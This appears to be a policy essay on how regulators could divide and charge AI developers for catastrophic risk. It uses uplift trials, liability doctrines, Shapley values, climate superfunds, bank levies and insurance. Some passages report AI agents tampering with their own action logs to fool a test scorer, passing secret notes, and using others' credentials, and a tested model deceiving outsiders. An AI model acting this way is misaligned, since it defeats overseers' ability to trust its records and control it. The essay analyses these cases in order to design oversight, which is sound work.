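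If R is 1.42, about 30 percent of successes would not have happened without AI. The plausible range is 0 to 62 percent, which is too wide for calculating a bill. So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The models it tested are also well over a year old, and they came from three companies and were tested together, so its results don't show how to divide the effect among those companies.

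Results were very different for biology tasks done on a computer, where novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (Zhang 2026, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*). Part of the difference from Hong's study may come from physical skills that are hard to learn from text. People in both of Hong's groups rated YouTube as their most useful resource.

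The results also depend on who is using the model. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) advises against directly comparing estimates from such different kinds of studies and recommends reporting uplift separately for different users. A lone beginner may gain information but still lack the skill to use it. A government laboratory may improve by a smaller percentage, but that improvement could be more dangerous.

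*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists a trial that reported uplift of 2.53 times for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and 1.70 times for its smaller Sonnet 4. (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.) Under the formula, the probability that the model caused a success achieved with its help would be 60 percent for Opus 4 and 41 percent for Sonnet 4, so only Opus 4 would more likely than not be the cause. These ratios measure performance in a trial, not how many people would attempt an attack or how many attempts would succeed.

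### How marginal risk can shrink to nothing

The choice of baseline can matter more than the measurement. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a paper from the AI governance research organization GovAI, lists several possible baselines, including human performance, the world at an earlier date and the company's own previous model. Developers can also compare a new model with those their competitors have already released.

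Suppose the yearly chance of an attack is 2 in 10,000 without AI and 3 in 10,000 once four developers have released similar models. If any one of them withdrew its model, attackers would switch to another and the chance would stay at 3 in 10,000. Each developer can therefore truthfully report a marginal risk of zero, and a charge based on those reports would collect nothing, even though the four together have raised the risk by half.

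The same thing can happen gradually. If ten successive models each raise the existing risk by 5 percent, and regulators ignore increases of 5 percent or less, the total risk rises by 63 percent without any model attracting attention. Ziosi and colleagues call this a "boiling frog" dynamic.

Beam, an open-weight model from November 2026, is a real example. It answered 61 percent of the questions correctly on a test of laboratory knowledge about human pathogens, where 31 percent would have been enough to beat the median expert. But four of the other 12 models tested scored at least 60 percent. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses the comparison with other models and calls Beam's contribution to biological weapons risk "immaterial relative to the open-weight baseline".

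Reflection AI also ran a small trial in which 20 people without a scientific education had five hours to plan the reconstruction of a dangerous virus. Ten used Beam and ten used Kimi K3, a rival model. The average score was 0.4 with Beam and 6.6 with Kimi K3, but 17 of the 20 people scored zero, and one person earned about 85 percent of the Kimi group's points. Reflection AI concludes that neither model gives novices material help. The many zero scores offer some support for this, but the trial could not measure what either model added because it had no group working without AI.

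Comparing a model's risk with that of rival models also weakens developers' incentive to be careful. According to GovAI, some companies' safety policies let them relax their safeguards if a competitor releases a similar model with weaker safeguards. One careless release could then lower the measured marginal risk of every later model. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues against using every available model as a baseline because some dangerous models are already widespread.

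Comparing a model with its rivals is still useful when D is deciding whether to publish it. If equivalent models are already available, keeping it private may reduce the risk very little. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) accepts this reasoning but warns that a comparison at release does not show how much harm may follow, and recommends testing a model again when it gains tools or other abilities.

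A fixed baseline without modern AI makes more sense for a charge on the whole group. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* gives 2023 technology as an example and finds that developers are inconsistent about which kind of baseline they use. A fixed baseline would capture the whole increase from 2 to 3 in 10,000, but it would not show how much of that is due to A. Testing against it will also become harder as AI spreads. Even in Hong's trial, where the organizers blocked AI tools, four of the 76 people in the internet group reported using them occasionally.

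### What counts as a material contribution

New York's law uses a looser standard than the but-for test. IRMI reports that it defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work on a frontier model will "materially contribute" to a disaster. The disaster must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. It must also arise from a single incident in which a model gives expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, commits a cyberattack or certain other crimes without meaningful human oversight, or evades human control.

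"Materially contribute" covers some of the cases that the but-for test misses. If an attacker relies on A's model, A can contribute materially even though B's model would have worked just as well. Several parties can also contribute to the same disaster. But the definitions don't say how large a material contribution must be. One regulator might require a model to have supplied a critical step, while another might accept that it saved the attacker a month. The phrase also doesn't divide responsibility, since a company that contributed 10 percent and one that contributed 60 percent could both meet the standard.

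The single-incident requirement excludes many diffuse harms. If criminals used AI to steal $20,000 from each of 100,000 people in separate frauds, the total would be $2 billion, but no single fraud would come close to the threshold.

The law also excludes information that is publicly accessible "in a substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model", meaning a general-purpose model trained on broad data. This exclusion works like a baseline without AI, so A cannot excuse its model's output merely by showing that C's model would have given the same answer. That prevents some of the shrinking that occurs when developers compare themselves with one another.

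If someone posts C's answer on a public website, A could argue that the website is now a source other than a foundation model. The state could close this loophole with a rule that excludes material first produced by AI, but it would often be hard to prove where a text came from.

The exclusion covers only information, not other kinds of help. A textbook may describe a procedure, but a reader cannot show it a photograph of a failed experiment and get suggestions about what went wrong. Everyone in Hong's trial had access to public information, so any difference between the groups came from what AI added. The exclusion should cover a model that only repeats the textbook, but probably not one that guides a beginner through repeated failures.

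Another exclusion covers harm that a model causes in combination with other software if the model "did not materially contribute" to the harm. This adds little to the main definition, though it could protect a developer whose model only wrote the emails in an attack that other software carried out.

### What reports, logs and identifiers can prove

An incident report can establish what happened, when, and which model was involved. But New York's definition of a critical safety incident is narrow, and might not have covered either of the July 2026 incidents had the law been in force. Loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring can also count, but only if this shows materially greater catastrophic risk and did not happen in a test designed to provoke deception. The deception provision might cover OpenAI's agents,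 which altered records of their own actions, but probably not the AISI test, where the model deceived outsiders instead of Anthropic.

The number of reports would be a poor basis for a charge. A developer that monitors its agents closely will find more incidents than one that doesn't, so a charge per report would reward developers for monitoring less. Reports also rarely include the number of runs in which nothing went wrong. AISI published the total number of runs for both models involved, and without those totals nobody could calculate how often each model misbehaved.

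Usage logs provide stronger evidence because they can record what a user asked, what the model answered and which actions an agent took. They cannot show what the user would have done without the model, and they are less reliable if agents can alter them. Forlini reports that OpenAI's agents ran a large project to tamper with the logs of their own actions, mainly to fool the system that scored their test. Developers should store a copy that the agents cannot reach.

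The company with the most to lose from disclosure usually controls the logs. Fortune's *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months* (2026) reports that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, personally asked OpenAI to release redacted records of the agents' actions. OpenAI later gave METR and Redwood Research about 1,300 agent transcripts, including the models' written reasoning, but asked them to examine only July 7 to July 13. A regulator that bases charges on logs would need the power to choose which dates to examine.

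An agent identifier is a label that identifies the company or customer an agent works for to websites and other agents. A digitally signed label can prove that a message came from someone holding a particular secret key, but not that the sender owns the key, because someone may have stolen it. A missing label doesn't prove that the sender is a person, since an agent can pose as one. The agent in AISI's test invented identities, and OpenAI's agents used other people's credentials.

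Identifiers should work best for ordinary mistakes, such as when a company's agent deletes a supplier's files and nobody tries to hide it. They will be least useful against attackers, and anyone running a private copy of D's model can leave the identifier off. For D, most of the evidence will have to come from testing the model before it is published, including how easily someone can remove its safeguards.

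## Dividing a shared risk among developers

A regulator with complete evidence about what each AI system can do still has to divide the risk that several systems create together. Suppose two language models, A and B, can each help criminals break into company networks, and a third product, C, finds vulnerable computers. (The letters here stand for products, not for the four developers.) A criminal needs only one model, so A and B are substitutes. C is harmless alone but makes either model more dangerous. The table gives the expected yearly loss for each combination of products on the market.

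| Products on the market | Expected yearly loss |
|---|---|
| A | $60 million |
| B | $60 million |
| C | $0 |
| A and B | $60 million |
| A and C | $90 million |
| B and C | $90 million |
| A, B and C | $90 million |

All three are on the market, so the regulator has $90 million to divide.

### Three rules for one loss

Under the but-for test, a product's share is how much the loss would fall if only that product disappeared. Without A, criminals would use B with C and still cause $90 million in losses, so A's share is zero. B's share is zero for the same reason. Without C, the loss would fall to $60 million, so C's share is $30 million. The test assigns the other $60 million to nobody, although there would be no loss if models A and B both disappeared.

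Standalone risk is the loss a product would cause if it were the only one on the market. It is $60 million each for A and B and zero for C. Shares set this way add up to $120 million, which is $30 million too much, and C's maker pays nothing even though its tool raises the loss by half.

The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published in 1953, divides a total into shares that always add up to that total. To calculate it, the regulator imagines the products reaching the market one at a time, charges each for what it adds to the total when it arrives, and averages each product's charges over every possible order. With three products, there are six possible orders.

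| Order of arrival | A adds | B adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 60 | 0 | 30 |
| A, C, B | 60 | 0 | 30 |
| B, A, C | 0 | 60 | 30 |
| B, C, A | 0 | 60 | 30 |
| C, A, B | 90 | 0 | 0 |
| C, B, A | 0 | 90 | 0 |
| Average | 35 | 35 | 20 |

The general formula is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here φᵢ is product i's share, n is the number of products, and v(S) is the expected loss when only the products in group S are on the market. The sum covers every group S that leaves out i, including the empty group, and |S| is the number of products in S. An exclamation mark means multiplying a number by every positive whole number below it, so 3! is 6 (0! counts as 1). The first bracket is the proportion of orders in which exactly the products in S arrive before i. C arrives first in a third of the orders and adds nothing. It arrives after A alone in a sixth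 of them, after B alone in another sixth, and after both in a third, adding $30 million in each case. Its share is therefore 0 + 5 + 5 + 10, or $20 million.

Splitting the loss into two parts helps explain the result. Either model alone is enough to cause the first $60 million, so A and B pay $30 million each. The other $30 million requires C and one of the models. C pays $20 million of that because nothing can replace it, while A and B pay $5 million each because they can replace each other.

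### The case for the Shapley value, and where it strains

Shapley showed that his rule is the only one that meets four conditions. The shares add up to the total. Parties that always add the same amount to the loss pay the same. A party that never adds anything pays nothing. Dividing two losses separately and adding the results gives the same shares as dividing them together. *Responsibility based allocation of cartel damages* (2023) uses a similar argument for companies that illegally fixed prices. The paper also requires that the shares not depend on the currency or on whether the companies measure their goods in tons or liters.

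Legal scholars have applied the idea to injuries that several people cause. In *How to share joint liability*, Dehez and Ferey (2013) start from the harm each group of wrongdoers could have caused, the kind of information in the first table. They call a division acceptable if no group can object to it, and show that versions of the Shapley value meet this test.

The AI example is harder because every division of the $90 million loss, including Shapley's, leaves somebody with a reasonable complaint. If each product, and each group of products, must pay at least what it would have caused alone, A and B would owe at least $120 million between them, which is more than the whole loss. If no product or group may pay more than it would have caused alone, C would pay nothing and A and B would pay at most $60 million together, leaving at least $30 million unpaid.

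Adjusting the shares for carelessness can also go wrong. *Multiple Causation, Apportionment, and the Shapley Value* (Ferey and Dehez, 2016) looks at injuries that follow one another and shows that a weighted Shapley value matches an approach in American law that divides damages by causation and then by responsibility. A party with a larger weight is more likely to come late in the order. When two models are substitutes, coming late lowers a model's share, because the other model has already done the damage. If the regulator doubled A's weight because its maker was careless, A's share would fall from $35 million to $25 million and B's would rise to $47.5 million. With substitutes, it would be safer to calculate ordinary Shapley shares and then adjust them for carelessness.

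### What a regulator would have to know

| Rule | Shares of A, B and C | Total | Estimates needed for 3 products | Estimates needed for 10 products |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| But-for test | $0, $0, $30 million | $30 million | 4 | 11 |
| Standalone risk | $60 million, $60 million, $0 | $120 million | 3 | 10 |
| Shapley value | $35 million, $35 million, $20 million | $90 million | 7 | 1,023 |

Standalone risk requires the least information because it assumes that products neither replace nor strengthen one another, so a regulator could test each one by itself. The but-for test requires an estimate of what attackers would do if one product vanished and everything else stayed the same. The Shapley value requires such an estimate for every possible combination of products, most of which will never exist, and 20 products have more than a million combinations. A computer can approximate the Shapley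 value from a sample of orderings, but someone still has to estimate the loss for each combination in the sample.

Errors in those estimates affect some shares more than others. Suppose the extra loss from combining C with a model could be anywhere from zero to $90 million, instead of exactly $30 million. C's share could then be anywhere from zero to $60 million, while A's would stay between $30 million and $45 million. The biology trial by Hong and colleagues was too imprecise to calculate a bill even for a single group of models, and no one has measured combinations nearly as well.

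The regulator must also decide what counts as one product. Suppose a third model, as capable as A and B, is circulating in private copies and the company that made it has closed. The total loss is still $90 million, but the Shapley shares of A, B, C and the orphaned model are now $22.5 million each, and nobody can collect the orphaned model's share. The shares are also $22.5 million each if, instead, A's maker releases two nearly identical versions and the regulator counts both. That company's bill then rises from $35 million to $45 million, although the danger has not changed. Counting companies instead of versions prevents this increase, but the orphaned model's share still goes uncollected.

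The Shapley value works poorly as a corrective tax. If A's maker withdrew the model, it would save $35 million, but criminals would switch to B and the loss would stay at $90 million. The charge could drive a useful product off the market without reducing the loss. C's maker would save only $20 million by withdrawing a tool that adds $30 million to the loss. The but-for amounts would lead to the right decision in each case, but they give neither model's maker a reason to add safeguards, even though the loss would fall if both did. The Shapley value makes more sense for sharing the cost of a common program than for influencing each company's behavior.

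### Paying by market share

Courts have had to divide harms with much less information than this. The best-known case is the Supreme Court of California's *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980). Judith Sindell and Maureen Rogers developed cancers they blamed on diethylstilbestrol (DES), a drug their mothers had taken to prevent miscarriage. Many companies had made DES, and neither woman could identify the one that had made her mother's pills. The court voted four to three to create market-share liability. *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories (1980)*, a summary from Arizona State University, explains that each producer pays in proportion to its share of the market.

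The rule suited DES because the companies used the same formula, so their pills were equally dangerous. Suppose 1,000 women each suffered $1 million in harm and one company made 10 percent of the pills. That company probably caused about 100 of the injuries, or $100 million in harm. Under the rule it pays 10 percent of each woman's damages, which also comes to $100 million, although most of that money goes to women injured by other companies' pills.

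The California court let a company avoid liability by proving that it had not made the pills in question. New York's highest court removed that defense in *Hymowitz v. Eli Lilly* (1989). Liability there is already quite close to a levy, because a company pays for the risk it created for the public as a whole, even when another company clearly made the pill.

Dividing damages by market share works badly for AI models because their safeguards differ. Suppose one model handles 80 percent of all requests and helps with a serious crime once in every 10 million requests. A rival model handles the other 20 percent but helps with ten serious crimes in every 10 million. The rival helps with about 71 percent of the crimes, yet its developer would pay only 20 percent of the damages. The developer of the safer model would pay the other 80 percent, and its share would rise if it won more customers.

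The DES cases also began with an injury that people could link to a particular drug. A hospital whose records have been stolen may not know whether the thief used AI, and nobody can calculate a market share for private copies of an open-weight model.

### Paying by share of the risk

English judges faced a similar problem with mesothelioma, a cancer caused by asbestos that usually appears decades after exposure. Many victims had breathed in asbestos at several workplaces, and medical science could not show which employer's fibers had started the disease. Under the but-for test, each employer could avoid liability by arguing that another's fibers might have been responsible. In *Fairchild v Glenhaven Funeral Services* (2002), the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, held that an employer could be liable for having materially increased the risk.

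Four years later, in *Barker v Corus*, the same court adopted proportionate liability, limiting each employer's liability to its share of that risk. The share could depend on the length and intensity of the exposure and the type of asbestos. Suppose a worker spent five years with one employer, three with a second that is now bankrupt, and two self-employed, with equal exposure each year. The first employer would pay 50 percent, and the worker would receive nothing for the bankrupt company's 30 percent. Parliament thought this too harsh on victims and within months passed the Compensation Act 2006, which makes any liable employer in a mesothelioma case pay the full amount and leaves it to seek contributions from the others.

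Proportionate liability suits AI better than division by market share, because it accounts for intensity as well as quantity. A developer with weak safeguards could pay more per user, just as an employer with dustier air paid more per year. But asbestos fibers from different workplaces affect the lungs in the same way, and in *Barker* Lord Hoffmann confined the exception to causes that operate in the same way. Product C operates differently from A and B and has no effect without them, so its contribution can't be measured in doses of A.

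The problem of the bankrupt employer also arises with AI developers. A government that wants to raise a fixed sum has to decide in advance whether the remaining companies will cover the share of one that has failed or cannot be made to pay. A shortfall matters more for damages, which are owed to someone who was harmed, than for a research levy, which could raise less that year.

### Climate superfunds

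Two American states have tried to charge companies for a diffuse harm by formula instead of suing them one at a time. Vermont passed the first climate superfund act in 2024, after severe flooding the previous summer, and New York followed that December. Both acts are modelled on the federal Superfund law of 1980, which made polluters pay to clean up toxic waste. They would spend the money on adapting to climate change, for example on drains, roads and sewage plants. In February 2025 New York's governor signed amendments extending the period the act covers, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Governor Hochul Signs Revised Climate Superfund Law* (2025).

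| | Vermont | New York |
|---|---|---|
| Emissions that count | 1995 to 2024 | 2000 to 2024 |
| Who pays | Companies that extracted fossil fuel or refined crude oil and are responsible for over 1 billion metric tons | The same |
| Total | The State Treasurer's estimate of the cost to Vermont | $75 billion |
| Payment | Within six months, or in nine yearly installments | At once, or mostly over the next 24 years |
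| Position in late 2026 | In effect while courts hear a challenge | Struck down, with appeals pending |

Both acts impose strict liability, so a company owes its share even if it did nothing wrong. The New York formula, in the amended text from the New York State Senate, is

company's bill = $75 billion × (company's emissions − 1 billion tons) / (the same figure added up for all the companies that must pay)

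Suppose three companies are responsible for 21, 11 and 2 billion tons of emissions. Subtracting a billion tons from each leaves 20, 10 and 1 billion, for a total of 31 billion. The companies then owe about $48.4 billion, $24.2 billion and $2.4 billion. Because of the subtraction, a company just over the threshold owes almost nothing, which avoids the sudden jump that New York's AI law could produce. The liability section of Vermont's act, *Liability of responsible parties*, also divides the cost in proportion to emissions but has no such subtraction.

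New York's act excludes companies that lack sufficient contacts with the state, and its formula divides the whole $75 billion among those that remain. If the largest of the three companies were foreign and outside the state's jurisdiction, the second largest would owe $68.2 billion instead of $24.2 billion. A state that copied this formula for AI could charge American developers for the models of foreign companies outside its jurisdiction.

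A state could also count the same fuel twice, because one company may extract oil that another refines. Both laws let a refiner ask for a lower bill if the state has already counted the oil against the company that extracted it. An AI charge would need a similar provision for a model that one company trains and another fine-tunes and sells.

### What attribution science adds

Working out each company's share takes little more than production records and standard figures for the emissions from each fuel. The Carbon Majors database, mentioned in Good Morning America's early coverage of Vermont's bill, covers 122 of the world's largest oil, gas, coal and cement producers. The total to be charged is much harder to work out. New York avoided the problem by writing $75 billion into the law, while Vermont asked its treasurer to estimate what the emissions have cost the state and will cost it.

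That estimate depends on attribution science, which uses models to work out how much greenhouse gases have raised the likelihood of a particular flood or heat wave (Insurance Journal's *Climate Cost Report Underway Even as Vermont’s Climate Law Faces Lawsuits* (2025)). Vermont's deputy treasurer told legislators that scientists are very good at this for heat waves, but that much of the research on flooding in terrain like Vermont's has not been done yet (VTDigger's *Final reading Vermont’s climate superfund comes with complications* (2025)). The legislature postponed the report's deadline by a year, to January 15, 2027.

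*Carbon Majors and the Scientific Case for Climate Liability* (Callahan and Mankin, 2025) goes further and connects individual companies to economic losses. It estimates how much a company's emissions warmed the planet, how much that warming intensified extreme heat in each region, and how much the heat reduced economic growth. It then repeats the calculation without that company's emissions, which is a but-for test on a global scale. By this method, the emissions of 111 large producers cost the world economy an estimated $28 trillion between 1991 and 2020 through extreme heat alone. Chevron's share was between $791 billion and $3.6 trillion. The upper figure is more than four times the lower one, even though climate researchers have a century of temperature records and good data on who produced what, so estimates for AI are unlikely to be more precise.

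### The acts in court

Two judges ruled against New York's act in 2026. On August 31, Judge Brenda Sannes ruled for a group of states, business associations and coal interests, and on September 23, Judge P. Kevin Castel ruled for the federal government and permanently blocked enforcement. Both found that the federal Clean Air Act preempts the state law and that charging foreign producers would intrude on foreign affairs. New York appealed both rulings on October 23, according to Legal 500's *New York Defendants To Appeal Decisions Striking Down New York’s Climate Change* (2026).

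Neither ruling rested on the accuracy of the formula. Castel had sufficient other grounds, so he did not decide the federal government's claims under the Due Process Clause and the Commerce Clause. The objection that matters most for AI came up in the separate challenge to Vermont's act, where Justice Department lawyer Riley Walters argued at a March 2026 hearing that nobody can trace harm in Vermont to any particular source of emissions, let alone to oil extracted in Texas or Saudi Arabia. WTOP News' *Vermont defends its landmark climate superfund law against Trump administration lawsuit* (2026) reports that Vermont defended the act as an ordinary use of its power to raise revenue and protect its residents. The act was still in effect in October, according to Mondaq's *Second Decision To Block New York Climate Change Superfund Act Issued* (2026).

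The US Supreme Court may settle much of this in a related case. Boulder, Colorado, and Boulder County are suing Exxon and Suncor for climate damages under state law, and the companies say federal law bars the suit. The court heard the case on October 5 without Justice Samuel Alito, so it could split 4–4, which would let the suit continue (CBS News, *Supreme Court wrestles with energy companies' bid to block major climate-change lawsuit*). The decision was still pending on November 20, when Andrée, Christensen and Paul wrote in *How 3 Pending Cases May Reshape State GHG Liability Rules* (2026) that it could determine whether New York's act survives. Some states are not waiting for the ruling. Minnesota has a bill, and legislators in Washington and Connecticut plan to introduce their own (Mother Jones, *Judges keep striking down climate laws. Some states are fighting back*, 2026).

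### A ton of carbon and a unit of AI risk

A ton of carbon dioxide from Texas warms the planet as much as a ton from Saudi Arabia, and officials can calculate emissions from the amount of fuel burned. AI risk has no comparable unit, and two models with the same compute, revenue or number of users can differ greatly in how readily they help an attacker.

Suppose three products would cause losses of $40 million, $30 million and $20 million alone, and every combination causes exactly the sum of its parts. The but-for test, standalone risk and the Shapley value then all assign each product the loss it would cause alone. The choice among these rules matters only when the parts interact. Climate damage isn't perfectly additive, since each further degree may do more harm than the last, but dividing it in proportion to tons emitted is a reasonable approximation. With A, B and C, all the disagreement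 among the rules comes from interactions, which a simple ratio of users or compute would miss.

Such errors can be large even when the data are good, as price-fixing shows. *Responsibility for Cartel Damages* (Napel and Welter, 2022) compares Shapley shares with the shortcuts lawyers have suggested, which divide the damages by sales, by profits or equally. It finds that the shortcuts mostly do not match each company's relative responsibility for the harm.

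### What banks' regulators do

Banking is a closer comparison than climate change because a bank that fails may be unable to repay other banks, which can then fail too. *Attributing Systemic Risk to Individual Institutions*, a Bank for International Settlements paper by Tarashev, Borio and Tsatsaronis (2010), used the Shapley value to divide this system-wide risk among banks. It estimated the losses in an extreme crisis for every possible group of banks, then averaged how much each bank added to a group's losses. A bank twice as large as another generally contributed more than twice as much risk.

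Economists have developed several simpler measures. One, called ΔCoVaR, estimates how much larger the financial system's losses could be in a bad period when a particular bank is in distress than when that bank is in its normal state. Another is based on how far a bank's shares fall on the days when the whole market does worst. These measures rely on long records of share prices, but AI has no equivalent record of near-catastrophes.

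If a regulator uses such measures to make one bank hold more capital, that bank and the banks that lend to it become safer, which changes every bank's share of the risk. Gauthier, Lehar and Souissi (2012), in *Macroprudential Capital Requirements and Systemic Risk*, therefore repeated the calculation for Canadian banks until each bank's capital matched its contribution under the new requirements. They tried five ways of dividing the risk, including the Shapley value, and all five led to requirements that made a crisis about 25 percent less likely.

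The international rule for the largest banks uses a simple score rather than the Shapley value. The Basel Committee, which sets global banking standards, scores each bank on its size, its links to other institutions, how hard its services would be to replace, its complexity and its business abroad. The five categories count equally, and banks with high scores must hold extra capital. Bank regulators have far better data than AI regulators do, but they still chose a score that they can publish and check, and left the sophisticated measures mostly to research. An AI regulator would have good reason to do the same, and could use Shapley calculations on a few well-studied scenarios to see whether its formula is badly wrong.

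### Are rough shares fair enough?

Rough shares are usually defended on the ground that a levy pays for a shared program from which all the companies may benefit, and that the government can correct the formula the following year. An error matters more when a court orders damages, because the court is finding that a company harmed a particular person, and a mistake makes the wrong party pay for that harm. A levy can also be set well below the harm. New York's legislature justified collecting $75 billion from fossil fuel companies partly on the ground that the largest of them bear a much higher share of responsibility than that sum represents. If a levy collects only a tenth of the expected loss, even a company that pays twice its proper share pays a fifth of the harm attributable to it.

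The objection to rough shares is that they make careful companies pay for careless ones. Suppose A's maker improves its safeguards, so that A would cause a loss of only $30 million alone and $60 million with C. B's maker does nothing, and criminals switch to B, so the total loss stays at $90 million. The Shapley shares become $20 million for A, $50 million for B and $20 million for C. With equal shares, each maker would still pay $30 million, so A's maker would pay $10 million too much and B's maker $20 million too little.

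How much this matters depends on the size of the charge. If the safeguards cost A's maker $12 million a year and the charge were $90 million, Shapley shares would make the safeguards worthwhile by reducing the maker's bill by $15 million. Equal shares would not reduce the bill. If the charge were only $9 million, even perfect Shapley shares would save the maker just $1.5 million, far less than the safeguards cost. Rough shares would overcharge it by $1 million, which would hardly affect its decision.

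Rough shares are therefore good enough for a small levy that pays for common research, if companies can see the formula and contest mistakes. Damages, or a charge as large as the expected harm, would require more accurate shares, because errors could determine which companies survive. The case for using rough shares in a small levy also assumes that the expected harm is much larger than the levy. If the expected harm is only $5 million a year, a $9 million levy charges the companies as a group more than the harm they are expected to cause.

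The careful company has a much stronger complaint about being charged the same as other developers when the regulator already has test results showing that its model is safer. The regulator can then no longer justify equal bills by saying it doesn't know how the risks differ, and it should adjust the bills for risk.

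## Setting the charge by how risky a developer is

Under the revenue levy, A pays $50 million whether it tests its next model for a week or for three months. If the longer testing costs an extra $15 million, A bears that cost and gets no reduction in its levy. Bank regulators and insurers deal with the same problem by charging more where the risk is higher, and several proposals would do this for AI.

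### When a company could not pay for the harm

Lawsuits should already reward care, since a company that causes less harm pays less in damages. But a company can't pay more than it has. Lawyers call a company judgment-proof when its assets are too small to compensate its victims in full.

Suppose D is worth $5 billion and its model has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing a $100 billion disaster for which D would be liable. The expected harm is $100 million a year, but D expects to pay only $5 million of it, because it can't lose more than $5 billion. A $20 million safety program that halved the chance would prevent $50 million of expected harm but save D only $2.5 million, so D would skip it.

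Safety is cheaper for a nearly insolvent company than for a rich one, because the money it spends on safety would otherwise have gone to its victims. But this effect matters little when a disaster is unlikely, according to Cristian Trout's *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025). Trout, who works for a company that insures AI, also asked whether AI developers could pay a $20 billion claim, about the most cover any one company can buy. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon easily could, but most AI start-ups could not. Anthropic and OpenAI might have managed it only by raising more money from investors.

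Those judgments used figures from mid-2025 and are out of date for Anthropic. It listed its shares on November 19, 2026, and now has about $230 billion in cash, according to The Irish Times' *Anthropic shares jump 17% after record Wall Street listing* (2026). That would cover Trout's claim 11 times over. But the company plans to spend $900 billion on computing infrastructure by 2045 and isn't holding the cash in reserve for victims. Investors would probably be slow to replace the money after a disaster. Anthropic is still judgment-proof against a $1 trillion loss, and a company like D is against much smaller ones.

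A charge collected in advance avoids this problem, because D pays while it still has money. But it is hard to make the charge depend on how dangerous D is.

### A levy with a risk multiplier

The simplest design keeps the levy and multiplies each company's share by a risk rating. The European Union does this with banks, which pay into funds for dealing with failing banks in an orderly way. Under *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2015/63* (2015), the authorities multiply each bank's basic contribution by a rating between 0.8 and 1.5. Half of the rating depends on the bank's exposure to losses, including how much capital it has. The stability of its funding counts for 20 percent and its importance to the financial system for 10 percent. The other 20 percent covers matters such as complexity and past public rescues.

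In the AI example, suppose the regulator rates A as the safest developer and D as the riskiest. It multiplies each developer's revenue share by its rating, which gives a total of $90.5 million, and then scales every bill up by the same proportion to reach $100 million.

| Developer | Share by revenue | Multiplier | Adjusted share | Final bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $50 million | 0.8 | $40 million | $44.2 million |
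| B | $30 million | 1 | $30 million | $33.1 million |
| C | $19 million | 1 | $19 million | $21.0 million |
| D | $1 million | 1.5 | $1.5 million | $1.7 million |

A saves $5.8 million, which is a useful reward. But D's high risk rating adds only about $660,000 to its bill, because its revenue is so small. Going from the worst rating to the best would save D about $770,000, roughly the cost of two technical staff. B and C have average ratings but together pay $5.1 million more, which covers most of A's discount.

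The multiplier works better on a base that already reflects D's training. If the regulator divides the budget half by revenue and half by compute before applying the same ratings, D pays $16.4 million. The best rating would cut that to $9.4 million, saving D $7 million a year, which could pay for serious safety work.

The EU's range is also narrow. The riskiest bank pays less than twice as much as the safest bank of the same size, whereas one AI model might be ten times as likely as another to help a criminal. A range from 0.2 to 5 would raise D's bill under the revenue levy to $7.8 million and cut A's to $15.6 million. But mistakes would then be expensive. If A deserved a 1 and the regulator gave it a 0.2, A would pay $32 million too little and the others would make up the difference.

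Two details of the bank rules would be worth copying. Small banks pay a fixed sum of between €1,000 and €50,000, but the authorities can withdraw this treatment from a bank whose risk is out of proportion to its size, as D's is. A bank that doesn't hand over its data by January 31 may get the highest multiplier, and an AI regulator could do the same to a developer that refuses to admit testers.

### Compulsory insurance

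Officials rate the developers under a multiplier, but under compulsory insurance the rating comes from an insurer, which loses money if its rating is wrong. The insurer estimates the claims it expects to pay and adds an amount for costs, profit and uncertainty. If D buys $50 million of cover and the insurer puts the chance of a full claim at 2 percent a year, the expected claims are $1 million, and a 40 percent addition makes the premium $1.4 million. If D persuades the insurer that the chance is only 1 percent, the premium falls to $700,000.

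The law would have to make D buy the insurance, because D has little reason to insure against losses it would never pay. Trout cites research finding that bankruptcy protection made drilling companies less careful and that requiring insurance helped.

AI insurers already try to measure risk. Trout's employer, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, has auditors try to make an AI agent leak data or act dangerously. Good results can lead to better insurance terms, Fortune (2025) reported. Other underwriters ask for test results, records of bias testing and descriptions of how people supervise the system, according to Help Net Security's *When AI quietly breaks things, who pays?* (2026).

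The insurance cover on sale is tiny compared with the possible losses. Munich Re insures against errors by AI models up to $50 million, according to Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, and the specialist Armilla offers up to $25 million per customer, according to Beinsure. In October 2025 OpenAI had about $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks and was considering setting aside investors' money to insure itself, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds*. The largest developers would buy billions of dollars of cover if they could, but the head of Testudo, a British AI insurer, says in the Hindustan Times article that it doesn't exist.

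Ordinary insurers are preparing to stop covering harm from generative AI. Verisk, which writes the standard policy wording for most American business insurance, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. According to National Law Review's *The AI Exclusion Wave*, one form, CG 40 47, removes cover for injuries, property damage and harms such as defamation, while another, CG 40 48, leaves physical harm covered. Insurers had filed 2,369 generative AI exclusions for general liability policies in 49 states by mid-2026, Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* reports.

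A filing only gives an insurer the option to use an exclusion. AIG says it adopts Verisk's forms automatically, and the broker Marsh has told insurers it will send clients elsewhere if they impose AI exclusions. For now, most insured AI risk is in policies that neither mention AI nor exclude it.

Specialist AI insurance policies also have gaps. Bloomberg Law found some that cover only a declared model used for its declared purpose. These would not cover the altered copies of D's model that strangers run. It found others that exclude "black-box" systems whose behavior the customer can't explain. Read strictly, that exclusion would apply to every frontier model.

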